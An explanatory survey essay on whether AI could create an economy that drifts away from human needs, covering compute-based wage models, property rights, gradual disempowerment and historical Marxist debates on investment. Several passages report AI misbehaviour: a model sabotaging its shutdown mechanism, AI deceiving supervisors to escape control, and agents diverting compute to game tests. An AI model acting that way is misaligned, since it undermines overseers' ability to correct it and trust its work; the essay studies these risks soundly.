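A broader objection is that people will choose which machines to copy. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to animal domestication, in which breeders select for docility. Developers also redesign systems deliberately and borrow ideas from one another, so small inherited errors may matter less than they do in nature. Boudry and Friederich agree that machines reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

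Others think that supervision would fail unless it were perfect. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels compare attempts to control AI reproduction to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. They add that developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems deceive their supervisors, whereas breeders never selected animals for abilities that would help them escape control.

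This makes domestication a less reassuring precedent, but the danger still depends on machines copying themselves in large numbers, which Ely and Szentes assume in their model. If companies instead install each new machine's software from a master copy, an error in one machine will not pass to the next.

### Whether machines need wants of their own

The most common objection to an economy of machine customers is that machines do not want anything. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a blockchain-based foundation for machine commerce, accepts that machines "lack intrinsic motivation", have "no autonomous drive for survival or prosperity", and must get their goals from people. If so, a machine's purchases may just be purchases its owner makes through it.

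A seller needs only a buyer who can pay. The buyer must control some resources and have a rule for using them, but someone else can supply the rule. For example, a charitable trust can go on buying coal for a village long after its founder has died. Its orders keep the coal merchant in business even though the trust has no desires of its own. A machine with a bank account and an instruction to keep itself running could be a customer in the same sense.

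A machine pursuing a goal that people gave it may also buy things they never mentioned. Korinek draws on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a sufficiently intelligent agent will seek to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal. Existing systems show some signs of this. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. One such result does not establish that machines have a lasting drive to survive, or that they would create steady demand for goods such as spare parts.

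It is also unclear how consistently AI systems pursue anything. Hadfield and Koh report that language models chose as if they had consistent preferences in some experiments, but that other experiments cast doubt on whether those preferences are stable. In tests, many models did barely better than guessing on problems about maximising profit, but models have improved a great deal since then.

For now, people still set most of the rules. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes four stages in which AI calculates, advises, acts as a delegate, and finally interprets or sets its own objectives. Korinek thinks the economy is moving quickly from advice to delegation, as in algorithmic trading, where people choose the objective and software makes the decisions. AI delegates can trade with one another on a large scale without forming an economy of their own.

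Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether AI agents would start to trade without being told to. They ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, used three units a day to stay in the simulation, and used a little more each time it ran its model. Agents could earn energy by solving cybersecurity tasks, with three available each day, and could give or lend energy to one another.

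The agents made 86 energy transfers across the 12 main worlds, with none in two of those worlds. Many transfers went to agents that had too little energy to cover the next day's charge, and nearly all of these were large enough to keep the recipient running. When the researchers removed the instruction to survive from four further worlds, transfers remained about as common. When they instead made energy purely symbolic, so that an agent could run out and still continue, there was only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds.

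This supports the view that exchange depends more on what resources allow an agent to do than on whether anyone has told it to value them. But the models were trained on human writing, so they may have imitated people in a similar position.

The experiment offers much less support for a self-sustaining machine economy. The agents in the main worlds started with a total of 2,736 units of energy and earned only 944 more, while their daily charges came to almost 2,400. They lived mainly on what the researchers had given them, and the average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days. They also produced nothing for one another, because the researchers' software created the energy whenever an agent solved a task. In a closed machine economy, the agents would have to produce that energy themselves.

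## The case that human owners keep production tied to human wants

A machine economy needs energy, and at present people own the power stations. Many growth economists therefore expect ownership to matter more than work. Machines might one day do almost every job, but people would still own them, collect their earnings and choose what they made, so production would still serve human purposes.

### Restrepo's compute economy

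Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what such an economy would pay its workers. The model assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing capacity, or compute. For each kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done, L is human labour, Q is the compute devoted to the work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. AGI makes α finite for all work, though it may still be very large. The model also assumes that total compute grows without limit and that competitive markets pay workers and machine owners according to what they add to output.

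Some work is a bottleneck: output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work, or its value per unit, does too. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and doing research. Restrepo's July 2025 draft calls other work accessory, and the later version calls it supplementary. Output can grow without limit even if the amount and value of this work stay bounded. Hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics may be accessory.

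In the long run, machines take on all bottleneck work, the work that growth requires more of, even where people have a comparative advantage. Suppose machines wrote all the software and people did all the nursing. More compute would then produce more software but no more nursing. If growth required more of both, an extra hour of nursing would become so valuable that it would be worth moving compute from software to nursing. People can keep doing accessory work, which growth does not require more of, because its value never rises that high.

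A worker is then worth the compute that their work saves. If replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes 20 units of compute, and each unit could produce $1 of output elsewhere, the accountant earns $20 an hour. People who do accessory work that machines leave alone earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise firms would automate it. When all workers are alike and machines can do everything, the model reduces to:

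- output: Y = A × (Q + cH)
- wage: A × c
- labour share: cH / (Q + cH)

A is the output from one unit of compute, c is the compute needed to replace one worker, and H is the number of workers. With 100 workers like the accountant, labour receives half of all income if the economy has 2,000 units of compute and 1 percent if it has 198,000. As compute keeps growing, the labour share tends to zero, but the wage stays at $20.

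That outcome may be some way off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so all computers together would match at most 100,000 people. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use a lower figure for the brain and a newer count of chips. They calculate that Nvidia's chips could run about 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, if software were as efficient as the brain. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months, and at that rate the number of virtual researchers would match the world's population in roughly eight years.

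Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If 1 percent of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as 1 percent of workers earned in the old economy. In an efficient economy no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already add at least that much where they are, and their wages reflect it.

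The proof fails if land or energy is scarce, because people in the zone would have to compete with machines for it. Restrepo answers that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land, but this is less help to workers who own no land. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also object that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's economy is already partly automated, so workers may not gain from the remaining steps.

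Wages also depend on the path automation takes. If compute is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms lack only the know-how, machines take over each task as soon as they can do it. Workers with skills that machines still lack may then earn large premiums for a while, but lose them suddenly once machines can do all of their tasks.

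### When wages rise and when they fall

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same skills as the existing workforce, wages end up unchanged once investors have built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the two groups gain by trading, and the existing workers' total pay rises even though some of them are worse off.

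The survey gives a formula for wages when technical progress improves only machines. In simplified notation:

wage ∝ Y^(1 − ρ/(1 − r))

The wage is proportional to output Y raised to a power. That power depends on ρ, which measures how closely machines can substitute for people (1 means perfectly), and on r, the share of income that goes to land and other natural resources. If output grows a hundredfold, the formula gives these results:

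| Machines as substitutes for people | Natural resources not scarce (r = 0) | Natural resources earn 5 percent of income |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect (ρ = 0.5) | Wages rise tenfold | Wages rise almost ninefold |
| Perfect (ρ = 1) | Wages stay the same | Wages fall by about a fifth |

Labour's share of income falls by at least 90 percent in all four cases, so a collapsing labour share is weak evidence of whether workers are getting poorer.

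In the worst case, where machines substitute perfectly for workers and resources are scarce, wages eventually fall to zero. If resources earned 5 percent of income, slightly more than they do now, output would have to grow about 500,000-fold to halve the wage. But in Korinek's land example, where landowners receive half of output, the wage halves when output doubles. Energy or land could become that important if machines multiplied faster than the supply of either could be expanded.

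Better robots can also reduce wages by drawing equipment away from workers. In another of the survey's models, owners divide their capital between robots that work alone and tools for people. When robots improve, owners shift capital towards them until both uses earn the same return. If equipment receives a third of the income from human-operated production, wages rise only when workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots'. If robots improved by 10 percent a year, workers' productivity would have to grow by more than 5 percent a year for wages to rise. The technology that makes workers more productive has improved by only about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

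Past automation appears to have raised wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They expect further automation to raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. In their model, however, the benefit lasts only until the labour share falls to the level that maximises wages, so the estimate can't be applied to an economy in which that share is close to zero.

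### Human work as a scarce good

People may want some things partly because a person does them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Philip Trammell, shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep the labour share high. A person's satisfaction u depends on machine-made goods K and human services L:

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so nobody needs human services to live well. But prices depend on what one more unit is worth. For machine-made goods this is 10e^(−K), which shrinks quickly as they become plentiful. For human services it is e^(−L), which stays the same if the supply of labour is fixed. With one unit of human services per person:

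| Machine-made goods per person | Value of one more machine-made good | Value of one more human service | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

In the middle case, with the average budget set to 1, machine-made goods cost about 0.1 each and human services about 0.5. Anyone with less than 0.38 to spend buys only machine-made goods, so human services are a luxury. Rich owners would therefore pay much of their income to other people as wages, without any government making them. This could happen even if robots built all new robots without human help, because the scarcity is in the services people consume.

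Imas expects a milder version, in which the labour share may shrink but will not reach zero. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas described a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement, such as teaching, nursing and live performance. Imas's *What will be scarce?* reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. The experiment shows that people care about human origins, but a premium on art prints does not establish how much of a whole economy's income they would spend on human work.

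Trammell constructed the example, but he thinks the labour share will probably approach zero. Beaches, historical artefacts and raw materials are also scarce, and people may spend their money on those instead. Human services also take up time. If machines offered something far better to do with an evening, people might skip a human concert even if it were free. Inventors also keep creating alternatives to whatever is scarce. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent as companies developed other drinks.

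The best evidence for this view is a study by Joachim Hubmer that the essay discusses. Richer American households spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, and equipment has become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both trends should have raised the labour share, but it fell because firms kept finding new uses for equipment. Hubmer's data come from an economy in which machines could not yet do most jobs, so they don't show whether the preference for human work would persist if machines could. That preference may last longest in sport. Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine computers replacing athletes, since human struggle is part of sport's value.

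### Murphy's property argument

Owners of raw materials have more direct control over machines than customers do. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a hypothetical steel company and a maker of mining robots that buy from each other and expand forever. The economist Robert Murphy replied in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, that somebody has to own the iron ore. If people own it, the robots cannot multiply without their approval. To get ore, the two companies must offer its owners something they want, so the companies can no longer trade only with each other.

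Murphy also argues that prices derive from what final customers want. People enjoy wine, so bottlers will pay for grapes, and growers will pay for land. Likewise, steel is valuable only because it eventually contributes to something a final customer values. Yet Murphy counts charities and foundations as final customers, so a machine with money and an objective could be one too. The argument therefore depends on machines having no property except what people have sold or given them.

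In the comments on Murphy's blog post *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reader objected that robots that were very good at serving people could earn enough to buy all the land and ore they needed, leaving people on the margins of the economy. Murphy answered that machines would become independent only if an owner chose to release them. The reader replied that people who sold their land could still lose all connection with the economy, without anyone breaking a law, if they gradually spent the proceeds.

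Murphy's argument is stronger for owners who lease than for those who sell. An owner who leases out a mine can set new terms when the lease ends, whereas one who sells it can refuse only before the sale. Refusal also has to be widespread, because the companies in the loop need only enough willing suppliers to keep going. How much property people would keep over several generations is a separate question.

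### Security, control and income

Owners also need someone to enforce their rights. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer Daniel Filan describes the future Assadi has in mind, in which AIs do essentially all the work and people live on the proceeds of land and companies. By then AIs would have spent decades in the human property system, which they entered when they still had to work with people. It is less clear whether they would still respect it once they no longer needed people. Restrepo counts policing and national security as bottleneck work, so machines would eventually enforce people's claims against other machines.

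Growth models usually take such enforcement for granted. Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticises economists for assuming that AI will change the economy's parameters but not its basic structure. When the same reader asked what would happen if robots ignored property rights, Murphy replied that this would not be the economy Alexander had described. That is a fair answer to Alexander, but it means the property argument protects people only from machines that obey the law.

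Owners may have imperfect control even if their ownership is secure. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that entrust their compute to AI agents and cannot dictate how the agents use it. Each agent maximises a combination of the firm's profit and a score for some unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Suppose a unit of useful compute adds 2 to profit and, when the agent already diverts b units, diverting one more adds 10/(1 + b) to the score. The agent diverts 4 units, because the next one is then worth 2 in either use.

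Market prices partly limit this. When agents divert compute, firms need fewer workers to go with what remains, so wages fall and useful compute becomes more profitable. If its value rose to 2.5, an agent would divert only 3 units. But diversion also raises the risk of an accident that harms all firms. If that risk reduced expected profit by a fifth and left the scores unchanged, useful compute would be worth only 1.6 to the agent, which would divert 5.25 units. Pinter finds that an economy can settle at either low or high diversion.

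People own every firm in this model, yet some of the machines' capacity serves no human purpose. Pinter asked AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied that little capacity would be diverted in this way, but this is weak evidence about how real agents would behave. Owners can pay to check on their agents, but when all firms check more, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit.

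Even owners with full control would direct production towards their own wants, which may have little to do with what other people need. Suppose one person owned all 198,000 units of compute in the example. That person would receive 99 percent of income, and production would still serve human wants in the sense growth economists mean. The 100 workers could live as before on $20 an hour, unless the owner's projects raised the price of land or energy. Someone who could not work and had no property would receive nothing.

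Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with little savings may be unable to support themselves if AGI takes their jobs, and that inequality would probably grow even if many well-paid jobs remained. Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. Without a measure like these, only people who own something machines need have the power to refuse that Murphy describes. Thompson and colleagues add that extreme wealth could turn into political power, and that workers might then no longer receive the value of what they contribute.

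In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel expect full automation to concentrate wealth among the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors. Patient owners may want few consumer goods. Forethought's essay points out that rich people sometimes compete over who owns the most, and that two such rivals could in principle drive the labour share to zero by accumulating machines.

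## The case that firms could drift away from human needs without anyone choosing it

Some owners may build up machines because they want to outdo a rival, but others may reinvest, and hand decisions to software, only because a competitor would otherwise overtake them. Some writers think that with enough of these choices, production could stop serving human purposes, and eventually people's material needs, even if no machine rebels.

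### From a battery company to a closed loop

Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. An automated investment fund takes the place of the shareholders. Finally, the company switches from making batteries for family cars to making them for lorries that carry raw materials. Because replacing the staff is good for profits, the company can end up serving no human purpose without anyone wanting that result.

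In Alexander's example, a steel company and a robot maker could do without human customers because each accepts the other's product as payment. Murphy replied that they would still need to get ore from somebody.

Alexander also doubted that a whole economy would become a closed loop in this way. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to companies that sold to people. Nobody would pay to set up a loop that served no one, so it would have to form by accident. People also supplied the original capital, so they ought to be the "stockholders of last resort", though Alexander was unsure of this.

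Such an accident might happen gradually in a long supply chain. If 99 percent of the effort at each stage goes into what the next stage needs, only 37 percent still serves the final customer after 100 stages. Alexander mentions a plan to float platforms midway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the delay in signals, and wonders whose needs that would meet. But customers can drop a supplier that serves them badly, so errors build up only if they are too small or too obscure to notice.

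The AI researchers Critch and Russell argue that a loop might form without an accident, because automated companies can close deals faster with one another than with companies run by people, and so may come to prefer one another as partners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes their description of the resulting "production web", whose companies have no "production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". Murphy's objection applies to this web too, since its companies would still need a supply of raw materials, however quickly they made deals.

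### Selection for growth

Why would automated companies stop paying people? The ecologist Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, answers with a process like natural selection. Firms grow largely by reinvesting the earnings they retain. In simplified form:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Firms that pay out less have more to invest, so over time they make up more of the economy. Suppose two firms of equal size each earn 10 percent a year on their capital, and one reinvests all its earnings while the other pays half to its owners. After 50 years the first would be ten times as large as the second, whose share of their combined capital would have fallen from 50 percent to 9 percent.

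Pueyo considers the extreme case of this process, in which wages fall to the minimum that people need to survive and work, or to zero if machines are cheaper. Payments to households disappear because firms that make them lose out to firms that have no effective owner or are owned by other firms. Demand then consists almost entirely of firms' investment. People might survive in this economy as workers, since human bodies are made of common materials while machines may need scarce ones.

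The argument assumes that governments leave markets almost unrestricted and that technology is so advanced that it hardly limits firms. Pueyo also supposes that engineers have solved the technical problem of giving machines the intended goals and that competition still selects for growth, so the argument does not depend on AI disobeying anyone.

The argument also relies on retained earnings being the main source of growth. Firms can raise money from investors too, but a firm that would never pay investors anything should struggle to raise it. Reinvestment by itself doesn't take anything from shareholders, because their shares become more valuable and they can sell some of them. But when one person sells shares to another, people as a group have nothing more to consume. They would have more only if firms bought the shares, which is another payment to people that slows a firm's growth.

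The argument therefore depends on whether owners can insist on being paid. Pueyo thinks they could not do so for long, because owners who contributed nothing would be like parasites. Parasites in nature survive high death rates by reproducing quickly, but shareholders have no equivalent. This comparison leaves out the law, since a company cannot escape its shareholders by outgrowing its rivals if courts still enforce their claims. In Pueyo's scenario, though, governments mainly serve markets and increasingly automate their own decisions.

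### What institutions need from people

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments and culture as well as firms. Their economic argument starts with why the present economy serves people fairly well. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for a living, and they can pay for it because they do useful work themselves. They influence production deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and choices about what to buy, and also without trying, because firms need their labour and custom. If machines did the work, firms would not need to fear strikes, and people without wages would have less to spend.

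Several pressures would push firms to replace people with machines. Software can make decisions faster than people and is cheap to copy, while employing people brings payroll taxes and safety rules that do not apply to machines. If students and employers expect machines to take over a skill soon, they also stop investing in it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

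Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people live well on investments or public support, but machines direct a growing share of resources towards ends that mean nothing to people, so production separates from human purposes. In "absolute disempowerment", production separates from people's material needs as well. Machines outbid people for land and energy, and suppliers abandon the infrastructure that provides necessities. Some things, such as entertainment, could remain plentiful while food became unaffordable.

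A government could prevent this by redistributing income, but governments also serve people partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might resemble a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. Redistribution could even make matters worse, because citizens would depend for their income on a state that no longer needed them.

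The paper *Position* (2026) concludes that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to. It wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries are better evidence that a government can provide for its citizens while giving them little say, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

### Replies to the drift argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, accepts that people may stop earning wages but disputes that they would lose control of the economy. If machines are not paid, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition may reward an owner for letting AI run a business unsupervised, but it gives the owner no reason to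 let the AI keep the profits.

According to the essay, power is much more likely to end up with a small group of people. Those in charge of the leading states and AI companies would be few enough to reach agreements, and could ask truthful AI systems to warn them if they were losing control. A slow process would also leave time to respond. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power even though AI does what people intend is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

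This is a good objection to the claim that all people would lose control, but production could still stop meeting the needs of those outside the small group. The essay also describes how agreement might fail. With about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of firms adapting their models, customers might choose assistants that flattered them and played down long-term risks. People might come to think it acceptable for machines to spend resources on goals of their own. Those who objected would use less AI, and their share of wealth would shrink.

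In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People have often resisted disruptive machines. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

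Resistance would not necessarily correct the drift, however. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and expects conflict over AI with no guaranteed winner. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to make protest less effective. Jedlička also points out that countries will adopt AI at different speeds, and that the European Union's labour protections may help it absorb the shock. This would protect Europeans unless slower adoption left them too poor or weak to keep their own rules.

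### The post-growth critique

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to the pursuit of endless growth. They are "post-growth" economists, who think that rich countries should stop treating higher GDP as a goal. In their view, the present economy already fails people and nature, because humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries (estimated limits on safe environmental damage) while billions of people lack essentials. They argue that AI developed in such an economy would learn to pursue growth too, and might treat people as resources for its own expansion.

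Their main alternative is "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum needs at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. The economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" diagram provides the targets. Its inner ring marks what people need and its outer ring marks environmental limits, and the aim is to stay between them. O'Neill and colleagues propose these measures, among others:

- limits on data centres' energy use or on computing, because greater efficiency often leads to more use rather than less
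- turning leading AI laboratories into non-profit organisations with collective ownership, or moving development to an international body modelled on the physics laboratory CERN
- a preference for AI tools that people direct over agents that make decisions for them
- guaranteed jobs, shorter working hours, and limits on income and wealth

Developers do not train today's models to maximise GDP, so the claim that AI would inherit the goal of growth needs a further argument. Pueyo argues that firms under pressure to expand will choose whatever software helps them do it. But Pueyo's argument also implies that organisations with no owners to pay should grow fastest, so non-profit status, one of these remedies, would help only if an organisation's rules also restrained its expansion.

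The effect of a resource limit also depends on what it covers. A cap on a country's total energy use would make energy scarcer, and the owners of machines could still outbid households for it, whereas a cap on data centres' use alone would leave more energy for everyone else. One country would find either cap hard to maintain while its rivals grew, which is why Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI to work poorly without international coordination.

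Pueyo also recommends moving away from growth, and suggests that the threat might lead some rich people to support reforms they would otherwise oppose. They can protect themselves from many environmental and social problems, but not from firms that no longer need owners.

### Whether shareholders, customers and voters could correct firms

Shareholders can replace a company's directors, but many people hold shares through funds whose managers vote on their behalf. *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) concludes that no existing or proposed policy effectively constrains how fund managers use this power. *The Shareholder Democracy Lie* (2025) finds that the American proxy voting system favours company managers and large institutions over individuals. Ordinary shareholders therefore had little control over what companies did even before AI. Their income may be better protected, because fund managers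 still compete to earn returns for their clients.

Owners also have a historical reason for caution. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares people in an AI economy to the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats started with most of the wealth but lost power to industrialists. But they lost it to other people and kept enough to live on, so the example supports relative disempowerment more than absolute disempowerment.

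Consumers can influence a firm only if they buy from it, directly or through other firms. Drivers who boycott a car maker can hurt its battery supplier, but not a company that sells only to automated mines.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes placing AI agents in companies with human owners, answers the drift argument by saying that people would still elect governments and regulate AI even if AIs controlled much of the economy. People can vote without having money to spend, and democracies already spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. But those democracies still need other citizens to work and pay taxes, and no state has yet managed entirely without its people's labour.

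The clearest evidence that these checks were weakening would be failed attempts at correction. Shareholders might vote for a dividend and not receive it, or a regulator might order an automated company to stop expanding and be unable to enforce the order. Earlier signs might include new obstacles to shareholder proposals, which *Corporate Disenfranchisement* (2026) compares to a miners' canary. A fall in labour's share of income would be much weaker evidence, because it could happen while owners and voters remained in control.

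Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount it spends without supervision, and its share of GDP as distinct from the shares of labour and capital. These figures would measure how much people had delegated to AI, but not whether they could take back what they had delegated. Another useful measure would be how much of automated companies' profit reached people, and whether that amount rose when owners asked for more. For governments, the warning sign would be cuts to public services and civil rights as taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages.

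## Whether investment can take the place of consumption

In Pueyo's extreme case, firms stop paying people and nearly all demand comes from firms' own investment. More than a century ago, economists argued over whether such an economy could work. They disagreed about whether firms can keep selling their output when people buy less and less of it.

### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky first argued that investment can take the place of consumption in 1894, in a dissertation on industrial crises in England. According to *Tugan-Baranovsky and the West* (Allisson, 2022), he wrote it for Russian readers, who were debating whether their country would industrialise as England had. Western economists admired his account of business cycles but mostly ignored or rejected his theory of markets. Marxists argued about it for decades.

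The theory starts from Karl Marx's division of industry into two departments. One makes means of production, such as machines and coal, and the other makes consumer goods. Tugan-Baranovsky argued that if the two departments kept the right proportions, firms could sell everything they made, however little people consumed. For example, an economy might produce 60 units of machines and materials and 40 of consumer goods one year, then 75 and 35 the next. People would consume less, but total sales would rise from 100 to 110, as long as firms bought the 75 units of machines and materials.

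Tugan-Baranovsky took this to its limit in a passage that Bukharin (1925) quotes in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. In it, machines replace every worker except one, who keeps them all running. The capitalists also cut back their consumption, and the economy produces coal and iron in order to produce more coal and iron, until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might sound like "utter nonsense" but insisted that it was true. In his view capitalism exists to make profits, so digging coal at a profit is as reasonable as baking bread.

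He did not expect such an economy to run smoothly. Firms would misjudge how much of each product the others needed, and the amount banks could lend would rise and fall. But he thought crises came from these errors of proportion and not from people consuming too little.

### Luxemburg, Kautsky and Bukharin reply

The Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg thought that he had proved nothing about real economies. His evidence was a set of figures in which each department buys what the other makes, and she remarked in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) that figures can go on growing as long as "ink and paper do not run out". She later compared this method to answering doubts about a new railway by pointing to the passenger numbers in its business plan.

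Tugan-Baranovsky also had some real evidence, since industrial countries were devoting a growing share of their effort to machines and materials. Luxemburg accepted this fact but not his interpretation of it. The share rises wherever labour becomes more productive, because people spend more of their time making equipment and less using it to finish goods. She expected it to rise even faster under socialism, where production would serve human needs directly. A rising share of investment in economic activity therefore does not show that production has stopped serving consumers.

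Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democrats, made a similar point about supply chains in *Theories of Crises* (Kautsky, 1902), his review of Tugan-Baranovsky's book. A peasant household once grew flax and made it into linen with its own tools. By 1900, hundreds of firms might contribute to one shirt, including the makers of the rails and steam engines that carried the cotton to port. Production in a country that specialised in rails and engines still served consumption, though this could be hard to see because the shirts were sewn elsewhere. Kautsky also noticed that the calculation in which consumption falls applies only to the moment when a stationary economy begins to grow.

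Nikolai Bukharin, a Soviet leader and economist, thought that coal and iron had to serve some further purpose. If they are used to make textile machinery, the economy will eventually produce large amounts of cloth, and firms will collapse if nobody can buy it. If they are used only to produce more coal and iron, he thought the work had no more economic importance than paying a man to spit at the ceiling all day. This is a judgement about purpose, and it leaves open whether such a closed loop could keep running. Bukharin even conceded that it could not suffer from general overproduction, because too much iron would mean too little coal.

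These replies work well against the claim that the economies of 1900 had already stopped depending on consumers, but less well against the claim that an economy could do so. Luxemburg had a further argument against this second claim.

In her *Anti-Critique*, Luxemburg imagines an economy of three capitalists and their workers, who are one another's only customers. One capitalist mines coal, one builds machines and one produces food. Each wants to turn a profit into money, but the same money only circulates among them. She concludes that because nobody brings in more, the three cannot all grow richer, and at least one must find a buyer outside the group.

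Luxemburg's argument fails as stated, because a firm can make a profit by ending the year with more machines, even if it has no more cash. The same coins can pay for more trade if they change hands faster or prices fall, and banks can create new money by lending. But Luxemburg rightly objected that her critics assumed what they needed to prove. The Austrian Marxist Otto Bauer argued that capitalists who want to expand will buy the extra machines, so everything gets sold. She replied that capitalists always want to expand, and the difficulty is whether they can expect to sell what the new machines make.

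### Why firms may not invest enough

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki reviewed this dispute in a 1967 essay, which he included in *Selected Essays on the Dynamics of the Capitalist Economy* (Kalecki, 1971). He thought Tugan-Baranovsky was right that investment could take the place of consumption but had given no reason why it would.

An equation from Kalecki's earlier work shows how investment can replace consumption. Workers' wages return to firms if workers spend everything they earn. In an economy without government or foreign trade, the rest of firms' income must then come from owners and other firms:

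profits = owners' consumption + investment

Both profits and investment here include the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. If owners consume 10 and firms invest 20, profits are 30. If the owners then stop consuming and firms invest 30, profits are still 30. But if investment stays at 20, profits fall to 20. In an economy with no human consumption, firms as a group would earn what they invested.

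No single firm has a reason to invest for the sake of this total. A firm that buys a new machine pays its full cost, while the machine's maker benefits from the sale. Luxemburg wrote as if the capitalist class decided jointly whether to invest, and Kalecki answered that capitalists do many things as a class but "certainly do not invest as a class". If they did, he added, they might invest just as Tugan-Baranovsky prescribed.

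Kalecki's example begins with an economy that grows by 4 percent a year. Each year 3 percent of its equipment wears out, so firms must invest 7 percent of the value of their equipment. They keep doing so because sales have always kept up. Now suppose they become willing to invest only 6 percent:

- Investment falls by a seventh, or about 14 percent.
- Profits fall with it, and owners cut their consumption in proportion.
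- Firms that make machines and luxuries lay off workers, who buy less, until wages are also down by 14 percent.
- Firms now have more equipment than they need, so they no longer want to invest even 6 percent.

Nothing in the example brings growth back to 4 percent. Kalecki thought the economy might settle into merely replacing worn-out capital, with booms and slumps around that level. Steady growth is therefore possible but unstable, and needs something to support it.

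Invention is one thing that can support investment. A firm that invests today can use better methods than one that invested earlier, so it may expand even when the market as a whole is not growing. This would matter a great deal in an economy of rapidly improving machines, but Kalecki saw no reason why invention should produce exactly the amount of investment needed to keep all equipment in use.

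Buyers outside the system can also support demand. Luxemburg counted all of the capitalist system's exports to the rest of the world as extra demand, but Kalecki pointed out that the imports it receives in return compete for the same spending. If it exports 30 and imports 25, it gains only 5, and the foreign buyers must borrow the 5 or sell assets to pay for it. Government purchases can also add demand if the government borrows or taxes profits to pay for them, but not if it taxes workers, who then buy less. Kalecki thought that military orders were supporting demand in the United States in this way in the 1960s.

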